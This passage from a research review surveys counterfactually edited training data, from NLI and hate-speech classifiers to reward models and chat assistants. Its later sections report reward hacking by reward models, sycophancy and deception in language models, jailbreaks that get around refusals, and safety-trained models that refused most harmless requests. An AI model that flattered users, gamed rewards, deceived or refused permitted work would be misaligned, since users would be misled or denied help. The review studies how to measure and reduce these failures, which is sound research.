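| with "and false is not true" | 41.0 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 45.8 |

The edits cost four to five points on SNLI. On MultiNLI they gained BERT about a point and RoBERTa nothing.

On the test in the last row, Huang and colleagues found that training on the edits gave lower accuracy than training on the 1,700 originals alone. They suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. The row above supports this explanation. If the strangeness of the extra clause were the problem, the edits should also have lowered accuracy on "and true is true", but they raised it for both models. The accuracy gap between the two clauses is 9 to 10 points after training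 on ordinary pairs and 19 after training on edits. Scores on these tests vary by several points between runs, but the results for BERT and RoBERTa agree closely.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the edits brought no general gain because an edited example repeats most of its original and so gives a model less to learn from than a new one. They counted the distinct sequences of four consecutive words in each training set and found 21,500 in the originals, 42,500 in the set with edits and 60,200 in the ordinary pairs. Adding edits doubled the number of sequences, but only to 70% of the number found with new examples. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by varying the number of sequences while holding everything else fixed.

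### What an edit costs

If edits are cheaper than new examples, it may be fairer to compare datasets that cost the same. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, did this for BoolQ's yes/no questions. Crowd workers added or removed up to four words in a question, aiming to reverse its answer, and other workers checked the results. This turned 4,000 questions into 17,000.

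Let *r* be the cost of an edit divided by the cost of a new question. A group of *c* questions, one original and *c* − 1 edits of it, then costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*, and a budget *b* pays for *C* groups:

*b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) × *C*

With a budget of 1,500 and groups of four, the formula gives:

| Cost ratio *r* | Groups | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | about 536 | about 2,140 |
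| 1/3 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1,150 | about 4,600 |

Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and guess that a new one would cost $0.60, which makes *r* a third. At that ratio, they estimate that groups of four are more effective than 1,500 separate questions, by about 10% on Gardner and colleagues' BoolQ contrast set and about 5% on questions from another dataset, MultiRC. The MultiRC test has only 260 questions, so the gain there is roughly a dozen answers.

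They conclude that edits are worthwhile when *r* is 0.6 or lower. When *r* is 1, both training sets contain the same number of questions, and grouping made no difference on two of the three test sets. As in the NLI result, the advantage comes from getting more examples for the money. For NLI, Huang and colleagues cite evidence that workers take about as long to edit an example as to write one, which would put *r* near 1 and leave hand-made edits with no obvious advantage.

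Machine-made edits lower *r*, the time an edit takes relative to writing a new example. Polyjuice's time saving of around 70% would put *r* near 0.3 if writing a new example takes as long as making an edit by hand. Edits that nobody checks take almost no human time. Khashabi and colleagues simulated that case by adding up to three edits to each of 1,000 questions without counting the time to make them, and scores rose steadily.

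But people had written and checked those "free" edits. Unchecked machine edits are often mislabelled, as Sen and colleagues found with hateful posts. A language model can also write new examples from scratch. If a generated edit and a generated new example cost the same, *r* is 1 again, and the choice depends on which kind of example improves the model more.

In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) give a theoretical analysis of an automatic editor that guesses the most likely context of a text. Training on its edits may not make a classifier ignore the shortcut, and they describe a language task in which the classifier still relies on it.

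### Two valid features and a shortcut

Joshi and He, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give a reason why edits might make a model worse. In their example, a premise describes two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." Replacing "eating" with "drinking" changes the label from entailment to contradiction. Because only the verb differs, a model trained on both versions learns to compare verbs and may miss a contradiction that depends on a number, such as "three children".

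They formalise this with a linear model. The label *y* is 1 or −1, and each feature equals *y* times a fixed mean, plus random noise with a variance of 1. Features with larger means predict the label better. For example, the model could have a shortcut feature (mean 1) and two valid features, whether the numbers match (mean 0.6) and whether the verbs match (mean 0.8).

An edit flips the label and changes the edited feature to match the new label, while every other feature stays the same. As in Kaushik and colleagues' linear model, the unedited features then get a weight of zero, even the valid ones.

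The table gives the weights for this example and the resulting accuracy in three situations.

| Training data | Weight on numbers | Weight on verbs | Weight on shortcut | Shortcut still works | Shortcut is useless | Shortcut is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| originals only | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| edits change both valid features | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
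| edits change only verbs | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| edits change only numbers | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Even perfect edits lower accuracy on ordinary test data, where the shortcut still works. When the shortcut is useless, editing the verbs raises accuracy slightly, but editing only the numbers lowers it. When the shortcut is reversed, as in a challenge set, any of these edits improves accuracy. A challenge set can therefore make partial edits look more useful than they would be on most new text.

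Joshi and He also derive a condition under which partial edits are worse than none. When the squared means of all the valid features add up to 1, as they do here (0.36 + 0.64), the condition is that the squared means of the edited features add up to less than 0.767. This threshold is too high. Editing only the verbs falls below it, at 0.64, but raises accuracy in the table from 76% to 79%. It also reduces the average squared distance from the ideal model's output, which is Joshi and He's own measure, from 0.17 to 0.11.

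One step of the proof wrongly treats the edited and unedited valid features as uncorrelated, although both depend on the label. Correcting it gives a threshold of 0.5, so a weaker version of the argument still holds: partial edits do harm if they cover less than half of the valid signal.

### Training on one kind of edit

To see whether real models behave like this, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' NLI edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs and 700 edits of one type, then tested it on that type and on five others. They trained a comparison model on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs.

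The main experiment used one sample of training pairs, and an appendix reports the same experiment with five different samples. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary pairs. The figures for other types are plain averages over the five test sets.

| Type of edit in training | Same type, one sample | Other types, one sample | Same type, five samples | Other types, five samples |
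|---|---|---|---|---|
| words replaced | +4.5 | −4.7 | +6.8 | +2.5 |
| words inserted | +4.4 | −6.4 | +7.6 | −2.2 |
| phrases replaced | −1.5 | +0.5 | +1.6 | +3.3 |

Joshi and He conclude that models do not generalise well to types of edit they have not seen. The results from a single sample mostly support this, but those from five samples support it only for insertions. After training on insertions, RoBERTa got 58% of the negation examples right, compared with 67% after training on ordinary pairs (the negation test has only 80 examples). Training on replaced words or phrases helped with most other types of edit. They write in the appendix that most of the trends still hold, which is true of the gains on the type of edit used in training but not of the losses on other types.

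Their BoolQ experiment also showed some transfer. Replacing 683 of the 9,427 training questions with word-substitution edits raised accuracy on questions with changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%, and on questions with insertions from 57.1% to 66.8%. Negation edits raised accuracy on insertions but lowered it by two to three points on replaced words and phrases.

These results are moderately good evidence that related errors can become less common. Features overlap in real sentences, unlike in the linear model, so training on one kind of edit can help with another. However, workers wrote the training and test edits under the same instructions, so some of the transfer may come from learning the workers' habits. Geva and colleagues found no significant gain when they tested their retrained models on DROP edits that experts had written separately.

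### Edits that strengthen a shortcut

Joshi and He also looked at the NLI hypotheses that contain "no", "not" or "n't". Contradiction was the most common label for these in the original pairs and was even more common in the set with edits, probably because workers often wrote contradictions by inserting a negation. Similarly, pairs in which the premise contains over 90% of the hypothesis's words were more often entailments in the set with edits than in the original pairs.

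They then tested RoBERTa on examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions. On Naik and colleagues' stress test, accuracy was 49.6% after training with edits and 57.5% after training with the same number of ordinary pairs. On real MultiNLI pairs, it was 55.7% with edits and 63.3% with ordinary pairs. The MultiNLI result matters more because those sentences have no artificial clause attached. Even the narrowest claim for Kaushik and colleagues' edits, that they reduce reliance on shortcuts such as treating negation as a sign of contradiction, fails on these examples.

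### False alarms about sexism and hate speech

Content moderation has a similar problem with words for groups of people. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, replaced part of the training data with human edits and kept the total size the same. The table shows BERT's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the two classes.

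| Task | Same source, originals | Same source, with edits | Other source, originals | Other source, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Unlike the NLI studies, this one found that models trained with edits did better on text from another source than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. This result is some of the better evidence for general robustness, although each task has only one outside dataset. The models trained with edits had no advantage on posts altered by a program that swaps in synonyms or different names.

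The large gain on sexism came with a drawback, because the edits also made gender words a stronger sign of sexism in the training data. The workers had only turned sexist posts into harmless ones, and 79% of their edits changed a gender word. For example, "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport", which is harmless and no longer mentions women.

*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) examined the consequences by testing BERT on real posts that mention gender or other identities, and on HateCheck, a suite of short test cases. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flags. The last column gives an estimate of how well BERT separates harmful from harmless posts, from the same rough signal-detection calculation used for Tailor's swaps. Each cell gives the value without edits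 in training, then with them.

| Task and test | False alarms | Missed harmful posts | Separation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sexism, real posts | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% | 0.6 → 0.8 |
| sexism, HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| hate speech, real posts | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% | 0.5 → 0.9 |
| hate speech, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% | 1.1 → 2.5 |

The sexism test set of real posts contains 1,178 sexist posts and 1,046 harmless ones. When its training data included edits, BERT correctly flagged about 365 more of the sexist posts but also wrongly flagged about 220 more of the harmless ones. It mostly became more likely to label posts sexist, and on HateCheck it became no better at telling the two classes apart.

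The hate speech model did improve, and it made both kinds of mistake less often on HateCheck. For example, it stopped flagging "I absolutely adore Muslims". The hate speech edits went in both directions, and 55% of them changed an emotional word, which may have taught BERT to consider more than the mention of a group. The harm to the sexism model therefore seems to come from one-sided edits rather than from editing itself.

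### More varied edits

If a model learns to ignore features that nobody edits, editors could change more kinds of features. Joshi and He tested this by starting with insertions and adding one type of edit at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the number of types increased. This is the cleanest evidence that variety itself helps, and it is consistent with the gains on text from other sources that CORE and NeuroCounterfactuals made with freer edits.

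It is hard to keep edits varied when people write them by hand. Kaushik and colleagues' edits were better training data than ordinary SNLI pairs only up to about 2,000 examples, after which the ordinary pairs did better. A likely explanation is that later edits mostly repeat the same few types. Training on more BoolQ edits lowered the score on MultiRC.

Qiu and colleagues report that more diverse edits also helped T5 when it was trained with their contrastive loss. Its average on five outside tests rose from 58.6% with one edit per original to 64.5% with four, compared with 61.2% with 20,000 ordinary pairs. But the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, so quantity could explain the increase. Most of the advantage over ordinary pairs comes from the "and true is true" test, without which the averages are 63.9% with four edits and 63.3% with ordinary pairs. Matching 20,000 ordinary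 pairs with 8,300 examples is still useful if edits are easy to produce.

In 2021, Sen and colleagues got their best hate speech results on out-of-domain data by mixing edits to identity terms with other edits. In the 2022 study, such a mixture also reduced false positives without lowering F1.

### More ordinary data, or a different loss

Mixing in ordinary examples prevents most of the harm but hardly extends the repair to other types of error. In another experiment, Joshi and He used 7,000 training pairs, of which only 10% were edits of one type. Compared with training on 7,000 ordinary pairs, this raised accuracy on the same type by 3.6 points for replaced words, 0.9 for insertions and 1.2 for replaced phrases. Accuracy on other types rose by an average of 0.1 to 0.7 points.

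Qiu and colleagues changed the loss to try to keep models from neglecting unedited features. RoBERTa averaged 64.7% on five outside NLI tests when trained with ordinary pairs, 63.8% with edits, and 66.8% with edits and their contrastive loss. A contrastive method that used automatic paraphrases instead of edits reached 65.9%. For sentiment, their method scored 89.9% and the best method without edits scored 89.5%. Most of the improvement over plain training therefore seems achievable without counterfactual examples.

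### Aiming the edits

Huang and colleagues suggest that experts could direct crowd workers towards particular shortcuts. Targeted edits have worked better on related errors. Min and colleagues' subject-object swaps helped BERT with sentence types not in the added data, though it did somewhat worse on entailed pairs. On some challenge sets, adding Polyjuice's targeted edits worked better than adding more ordinary examples.

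Someone must identify an error before edited data can target it, and correcting a model's reliance on one shortcut is little evidence that it has stopped relying on others. Showing general robustness would require a separate test on text from other sources, and many targeted repairs are never tested this way.

### Stronger pretrained models

Edits seem to help less when the model is better pretrained. When Joshi and He tested on MultiNLI, BERT scored 60.2% after training on edits and 59.7% after training on ordinary pairs, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which had seen more text in pretraining, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% with ordinary pairs. Joshi and He suggest that RoBERTa can already learn the relevant features from the few ordinary examples that show them.

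Qiu and colleagues found almost no difference for RoBERTa on the same task, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Neither study found a gain. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are much smaller than current models.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Many recent experiments do not control for the amount of training data. In *Truth or Twist?*, for example, the training sets with edits were larger than the one without. *Macro* (2026), which introduces a generator for several languages, also adds edits to the full training set. Edits from its generator improved accuracy on two ordinary test sets, while edits from a competing generator lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. Extra data can evidently reduce accuracy if it is poor enough, but this design can't show whether good edits are better than new examples.

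Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *COFFEQA*, do match the quantity of training data. They train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher model on questions about a passage, using between 16 and 256 examples. For each edit, GPT-4o-mini chooses a new answer, such as a different person or date, and rewrites the passage to support it. A filter keeps the edit if the teacher gives the new answer and the passage makes that answer more predictable.

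One student trains on *k* original examples, and the other trains on *k*/2 originals plus an edited version of each. The table shows F1 without and with edits, averaged over the values of *k*.

| Test | T5 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| passages with the answer replaced | 66.7 → 69.6 | 49.2 → 53.6 |
| ordinary questions from five datasets | 66.4 → 69.3 | 66.2 → 67.7 |
| questions from three other datasets | 53.4 → 54.5 | 57.1 → 57.8 |

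Qwen2.5 gains most on the first test, whose changes are of the same kind as the training edits. Both models gain least on the three other datasets, and with only 16 examples Qwen2.5 does slightly worse on all three.

The comparison probably favours the edits. The originals in both training sets are those on which the teacher was least certain, and Kehelella and Dutta found that the student learns poorly from such examples. The student trained without edits gets *k* of these difficult examples, while the other gets *k*/2. Training a student on *k*/2 difficult originals and *k*/2 randomly chosen ones would show whether the edits themselves helped or whether almost any easier examples would have helped as much.

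## Edited pairs for current language models and reward models

Most experiments so far have focused on repairing classifiers and question-answering models that are small by 2026 standards. Larger language models make fewer mistakes on small edits, but some kinds of edit still change their answers. The reward models used to train chat assistants also rely on shortcuts, and researchers have begun to use edited pairs to correct this.

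### Which edits still cause trouble

The following tests of newer models use templates, paraphrases and inserted sentences instead of the expert-written contrast sets of 2020. They don't measure how much accuracy a current model would lose on those sets, but they show that some edits are much harder than others.

Gu and Chen found that GPT-5.4 handled single negations well but struggled with stacked ones. Larger models seem less affected by rewording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measures how often models give the same answer, right or wrong, to different wordings of a benchmark question. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, because some weak models kept giving the same wrong answer. These correlations don't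 show how much accuracy the larger models lose when the wording changes.

An inserted opinion can do far more damage. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct. Each problem ended with a sentence such as "I think this solution is incorrect". On test data where the opinion was usually wrong, the models ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one only 11% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They followed the user because they could barely grade the solutions themselves, ranking the correct one higher only 62% of the time without the opinion.

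Gender had a much smaller effect. When the same models had to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, they ranked 76% of pairs correctly on data where gender was misleading, and 79% when Matton and colleagues averaged out gender's influence. All six models have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and a model that can grade the maths reliably may be less easily influenced.

### How reward models go wrong

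A reward model gives each answer a score for quality. To train one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and ask people which they prefer. If the model gives the two answers scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that people prefer the first with probability

P = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

A difference of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%. Developers then train an assistant to write answers with high scores. If numbered lists raise the score whatever they contain, the assistant learns to write lists, a behavior called reward hacking.

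Two kinds of edited pair can reveal the problem. One changes only an irrelevant attribute, so the score should stay the same. The other changes only the quality, so the score should move. An invented example, for the question "Why does bread rise?":

| Edit | Answer | Correct effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| none | Yeast ferments sugar and releases carbon dioxide, which the dough traps. | – |
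| add praise | What a brilliant question! Yeast ferments sugar and releases carbon dioxide, which the dough traps. | none |
| add an error | Yeast ferments sugar and releases oxygen, which the dough traps. | lower |

Both tests are needed, because a reward model that gives every answer the same score passes the praise test, and one that rewards both accuracy and praise passes the error test.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

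Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models for five biases: length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They made each pair in three steps:

1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. It rewrites the answer to add the attribute, such as jargon.
3. It rewrites the result to take the attribute out again.

The pair consists of the last two versions. Both have been through a rewrite, so the traces that rewriting leaves should roughly cancel out.

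Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per attribute. Bharadwaj and colleagues then measured how often a model preferred the version with the attribute and how often it disagreed with the majority of voters, a rate they call "miscalibration". The four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preferences, disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. They preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

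The disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. Two judges choosing independently, who preferred jargon 47.5% and 20.9% of the time, would disagree on about 49% of pairs. The reward models' choices on the jargon pairs were therefore almost useless for predicting people's choices.

By contrast, the models and people both strongly preferred lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. Three general language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the answer that expressed more agreement roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

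The training data may explain some of these biases. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, so the models seem to have turned a slight tendency into a much stronger one.

### Repairing one bias at a time

To correct a bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither answer had the attribute. They used GPT-4o to add the attribute to the answer that people had rejected, then trained the reward model on the edited pairs with the preference labels unchanged. Each correction used 500 to 1,000 edited pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

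| Attribute | Preference for the attribute | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with all of the improvement coming from vagueness and jargon. The intervals are probably too wide because they don't account for testing the models on the same pairs before and after training. However, the largest gain, on vagueness, depends on votes by three of the researchers, who judged those pairs because the questions needed expertise. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

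The design of the new pairs may explain the mixed results. In each pair, the winning answer was already better, and only the losing answer has the attribute. A reward model can therefore learn that lists are bad, when it should learn that a list by itself doesn't make an answer better. The one-sided edits of sexist posts had a similar effect on gender words. The reward models' preference for lists already matched people's, so any reduction moved it away from what people prefer. Pairs with the attribute in both answers, or in the winning answer half the time, would avoid teaching the model to penalize the attribute.

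Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained models to correct biases toward length, jargon and vagueness together. Preference for the longer answer fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, and preference for jargon fell to just over 23%, close to the human figure. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. The three corrections could be combined, but the results don't show whether the models came to rely more on an attribute outside the training pairs, such as lists.

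### Teaching indifference without editing the style

Editing one attribute at a time requires knowing which attributes to edit. *RRM* (2024) instead targets any feature that raises a score regardless of the question. It adds comparisons in which an answer to the question is preferred to a random answer to another question. When a plain but relevant answer is preferred to a long, well-formatted answer about something else, formatting alone can't explain the preference. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found this approach effective.

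Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds edits of quality:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them, changing as little else as possible. The better version is the winner.
3. The program attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
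4. It keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and adds them to the original data.

The ties in the third step are pairs in which both answers should get the same score. For example, a correct and an incorrect explanation of why bread rises are equally useless to someone asking about tax deadlines. If the reward model still scores one higher, it must be responding to something other than how well the answer fits the question. Improving an answer often makes it longer, so the model could learn to favor length. But the same two answers appear once with a winner and once as a tie, and a model that scores by length alone would get the tie wrong.

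With Δ as the difference between two scores, the loss for a pair with a winner is −log σ(Δ). The loss for a tie is

L_tie = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 1.13 for a difference of 2 points and 2.02 for a difference of 4.

The table gives RewardBench accuracy (%) for Crome, RRM and ordinary training, averaged over the six combinations of three base models and two types of reward model.

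| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 96.1 | 48.9 | 63.5 | 78.5 | 71.8 |
| RRM | 96.4 | 59.6 | 65.5 | 84.7 | 76.6 |
| Crome | 95.3 | 60.4 | 74.6 | 90.0 | 80.1 |

RRM gained 11 points on hard chat questions, where Crome added almost nothing. Crome's advantage over RRM comes from safety and reasoning, where it helps to know which answers are harmful or incorrect. Some of that knowledge may come from Gemini, which wrote the better and worse versions. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B was used for the editing, Crome's lead over RRM on one model shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. The Crome paper takes the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than transfer the editing model's knowledge. That is plausible, but Gemma-3-27B is still three times the size of the model it helped to train.

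reWordBench tests robustness more directly by applying 23 transformations that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. In one comparison, Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of them. However, its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, while RRM's was 21.5% lower. Roughly three quarters of Crome's lead over RRM on the transformed questions comes from its higher initial accuracy, and the rest comes from its smaller drop.

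Crome's off-topic ties may not remove a reward model's bias toward long answers, because the model could learn to give all off-topic answers the same low score and still favor longer answers among on-topic ones. Crome also tests ties between two on-topic answers, made by rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its original style. These ties gave the best results on reWordBench, while the off-topic ties gave the best results on RewardBench. The rewritten ties are more likely to be mislabeled, because a rewrite meant to change only the content or only the style often changes both.

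### Editing the reward model instead of its data

*HARVE* (2026) uses edited pairs to change a reward model without further training. It introduces a test of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a version that exploits a weakness. The pairs cover 13 patterns of reward hacking, and all eight reward models tested had severe failures on some categories.

The last layer of such a reward model computes the score as *w* · *h*, where *h* is the vector that represents the answer and *w* is a fixed vector. HARVE uses a small set of pairs to find directions in which *h* moves when an answer exploits a weakness. It then removes the part of *w* that lies along those directions:

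*w′* = *w* − *UU*ᵀ*w*

The columns of *U* are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions. Movement along any of them no longer changes the score.

The paper reports that this worked better than fine-tuning and preserved general performance. HARVE deletes several directions at once, which may explain why it did better than the image experiments described earlier, where deleting a single direction worked poorly. If a deleted direction also carries information about quality, the model loses that information too.

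### Preferences have no answer key

An NLI pair usually has one correct label, but people often disagree about which of two answers is better. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement rates imply that, excluding pairs with no majority for either answer, all three voters agreed on about 57% of the vagueness pairs and only 16% of the length pairs. Three voters choosing at random between two answers would all agree 25% of the time, though these voters could also choose "tie", which makes full agreement rarer. The majority vote on length is therefore a very noisy standard, and even an ideal reward model would often fail to match it.

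It is also unclear which edits should leave the score unchanged. Extra length can be padding or a useful explanation, depending on the answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid deciding this by using people's preferences as the target. But people preferred the more agreeable answer about half the time, so a reward model that matched their preferences perfectly would still often reward agreement with the user. A developer who wants an assistant that doesn't flatter has to override some of these preferences.

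The editor may have the same bias as the model it is meant to correct. GPT-4o wrote all the answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, and it was also one of the judges that favoured agreeable ones. If an editor adds praise or bullet points whenever it improves an answer, the reward model learns to treat them as signs of quality. Crome's ties should counteract this, since they include the editor's own rewrites.

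In a test of whether Crome leads to better answers, Crome and an ordinary reward model each scored the same *N* answers to every question, and GPT-4 compared their top picks. With 4 answers, Crome's pick won 28% of comparisons and lost 14%. With 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. Crome won 67% of the decided comparisons in both cases, so its higher win rate with 32 answers came from fewer ties. GPT-4 may also prefer some of the styles that Crome is supposed to make irrelevant, which could distort these results.

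### Training assistants to ignore a misleading cue

Edited pairs can also train the assistant itself. Sycophancy is the tendency to adapt an answer to the user's stated view. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that sycophancy increased with model size and with training to follow instructions, in PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters. The models even agreed with sums they could otherwise recognise as false. Wei and colleagues added a user's opinion to each example from public language tasks and trained the models to give the right answer whatever the opinion was. These edits preserve the label and need examples with known answers.

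Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, remove that requirement by using the model's own answer as the target:

1. Ask a plain question, such as "Is 57 a prime number?"
2. Record the answer, here "No, 57 is 3 × 19."
3. Add a misleading cue: "I'm fairly sure 57 is prime. Is it?"
4. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the new question.

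The same method applies to jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get around a model's refusal. The target is then the model's refusal of the plain request. Irpan and colleagues also tried matching the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its outputs. Matching outputs gave stronger protection against jailbreaks, while matching activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. Because each model generates its own targets, nobody has to write them, and they don't become outdated when the model changes.

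Consistency training has the same weakness as Asai and Hajishirzi's symmetric loss, which is zero when a model is equally wrong on both questions. If the answer to the plain question is false or harmful, the training teaches the model to give that answer to more prompts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can entrench a model's bad tendencies.

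The model may also learn to ignore context that should change its answer, such as a correction or a legitimate instruction in a sentence the user adds. Training only on misleading additions can lead it to a crude rule, such as ignoring every addition. Training only on harmless versions of sexist posts can also produce a crude rule.

### Pairs that differ only in whether a statement is true

Chen and colleagues' best method against deception uses label-flipping edits to address this risk. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 propose training methods for ten kinds of failure in small open models, then test each method by training models with it. For deception, they used Gemma-2-2B, which often repeated a false statement from the prompt even though it answered correctly when asked directly.

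The winning method puts a statement into a passage and prompts the model to continue truthfully. If the passage gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the target is a short correction followed by the model's own answer, Canberra. If it gives Canberra, the target continues from the statement. The two prompts differ only in whether the statement is true, so the model can't succeed by contradicting every statement. The program takes the statements from short lists of capitals, chemical symbols and similar facts, so the labels are as reliable as the lists.

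This method closed 82% of the gap between Gemma's original score and a perfect score on the deception benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve. The improvement was smaller in open-ended conversations, where another model invented new situations and rated the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. That rating fell from 7.5 to 5.7. Accuracy at following instructions also fell by roughly 10 to 12 points, although some of the training examples were meant to prevent this. The edited pairs were one of several kinds of training example, so these figures don't isolate their effect.

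For sycophancy, the type of loss mattered more than the data. Ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap when the agents could use only public datasets, and 4.5% when they could build any training examples. When they could also use a loss that keeps the model's word probabilities close to those of a frozen copy of itself, the figure rose to 18.7%, and with no restrictions it rose to 26.4%. These figures each come from one run on one small model, but they suggest that better edits alone may not be enough.

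Chen and colleagues also show one error replacing another. When agents tried to reduce harmful answers on a single benchmark, HarmBench, the methods that passed a check that the model still answered harmless requests closed 28.6% of the gap. Those that failed the check closed 80.1%, so they would have looked better without it. In the worst case across this and a similar benchmark, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

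### Editing the input when the model answers

Retraining requires access to a model's weights. Matton and colleagues instead make the edits when a question arrives. Their method, counterfactual test-time augmentation, creates a copy of the input for each value of the shortcut, such as each opinion a user might give. It then averages the model's predictions:

*f*(*x*) = Σₛ *w*ₛ *M*(τ(*x*, *s*))

Here τ(*x*, *s*) is the input edited to have shortcut value *s*, *M* is the model's predicted probability, and the weights *w*ₛ add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a maths solution a 90% chance of being correct when the user approves of it, 60% when the user is unsure and 20% when the user disapproves. With equal weights, the result is 57%, whichever opinion the user really gave.

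Under the paper's assumptions, each shortcut value shifts the model's log-odds by a fixed amount:

logit *M*(τ(*x*, *s*)) = logit *f**(*x*) + λ(*s*)

The ideal prediction *f** uses only the relevant content, and λ(*s*) depends on how strongly the training data linked *s* to the label. Averaging predictions over the values of *s* with any fixed weights therefore ranks examples in the same order as the ideal predictor, but the probabilities can be wrong. For example, if a shortcut has two values and one accompanied 95% of positive examples and 5% of negative ones, its λ is 2.94 and the other value's is −2.94. Averaging with equal weights turns an ideal prediction of 70% into 54%, and one of 90% into 66%.

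The correct weights depend on how common each shortcut value was among training examples with similar content. Matton and colleagues estimate this from the probability that the model assigns to each edited text. This estimate can fail, for example when editing makes one version less fluent. Their full method, Select-CTTA, runs three checks on unlabelled data and uses equal weights if any check fails.

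They tested it on the two tasks above, using examples where the shortcut suggested the wrong answer. Some models had first trained on data in which the shortcut was highly predictive. The table shows the percentage of the time that a model ranked a positive example above a negative one.

| Task | Trained on the shortcut | No edits | Select-CTTA | Trained on balanced data instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
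| grading maths | yes | 6.2 | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| attorney or paralegal | yes | 27.1 | 93.0 | 93.8 |
| grading maths | no | 11.3 | 60.9 | – |
| attorney or paralegal | no | 76.2 | 79.2 | – |

The method removed most of the damage and did almost as well as retraining on balanced data. Retraining was clearly better on maths (79.1% against 67.6%) when the models had trained only on the labels and not also on the text. The maths edits were very easy because the program only had to replace one sentence at the end. Deleting that sentence ranked solutions about as well in models without the extra training (61.9%), but averaging gave more accurate probabilities.

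Averaging requires knowing the shortcut and running one query for each of its values. It is suitable only for features that should never affect the answer. A user's bare opinion about a solution is such a feature, but if the user points out a real mistake, averaging over the opposite claim would discard useful evidence.
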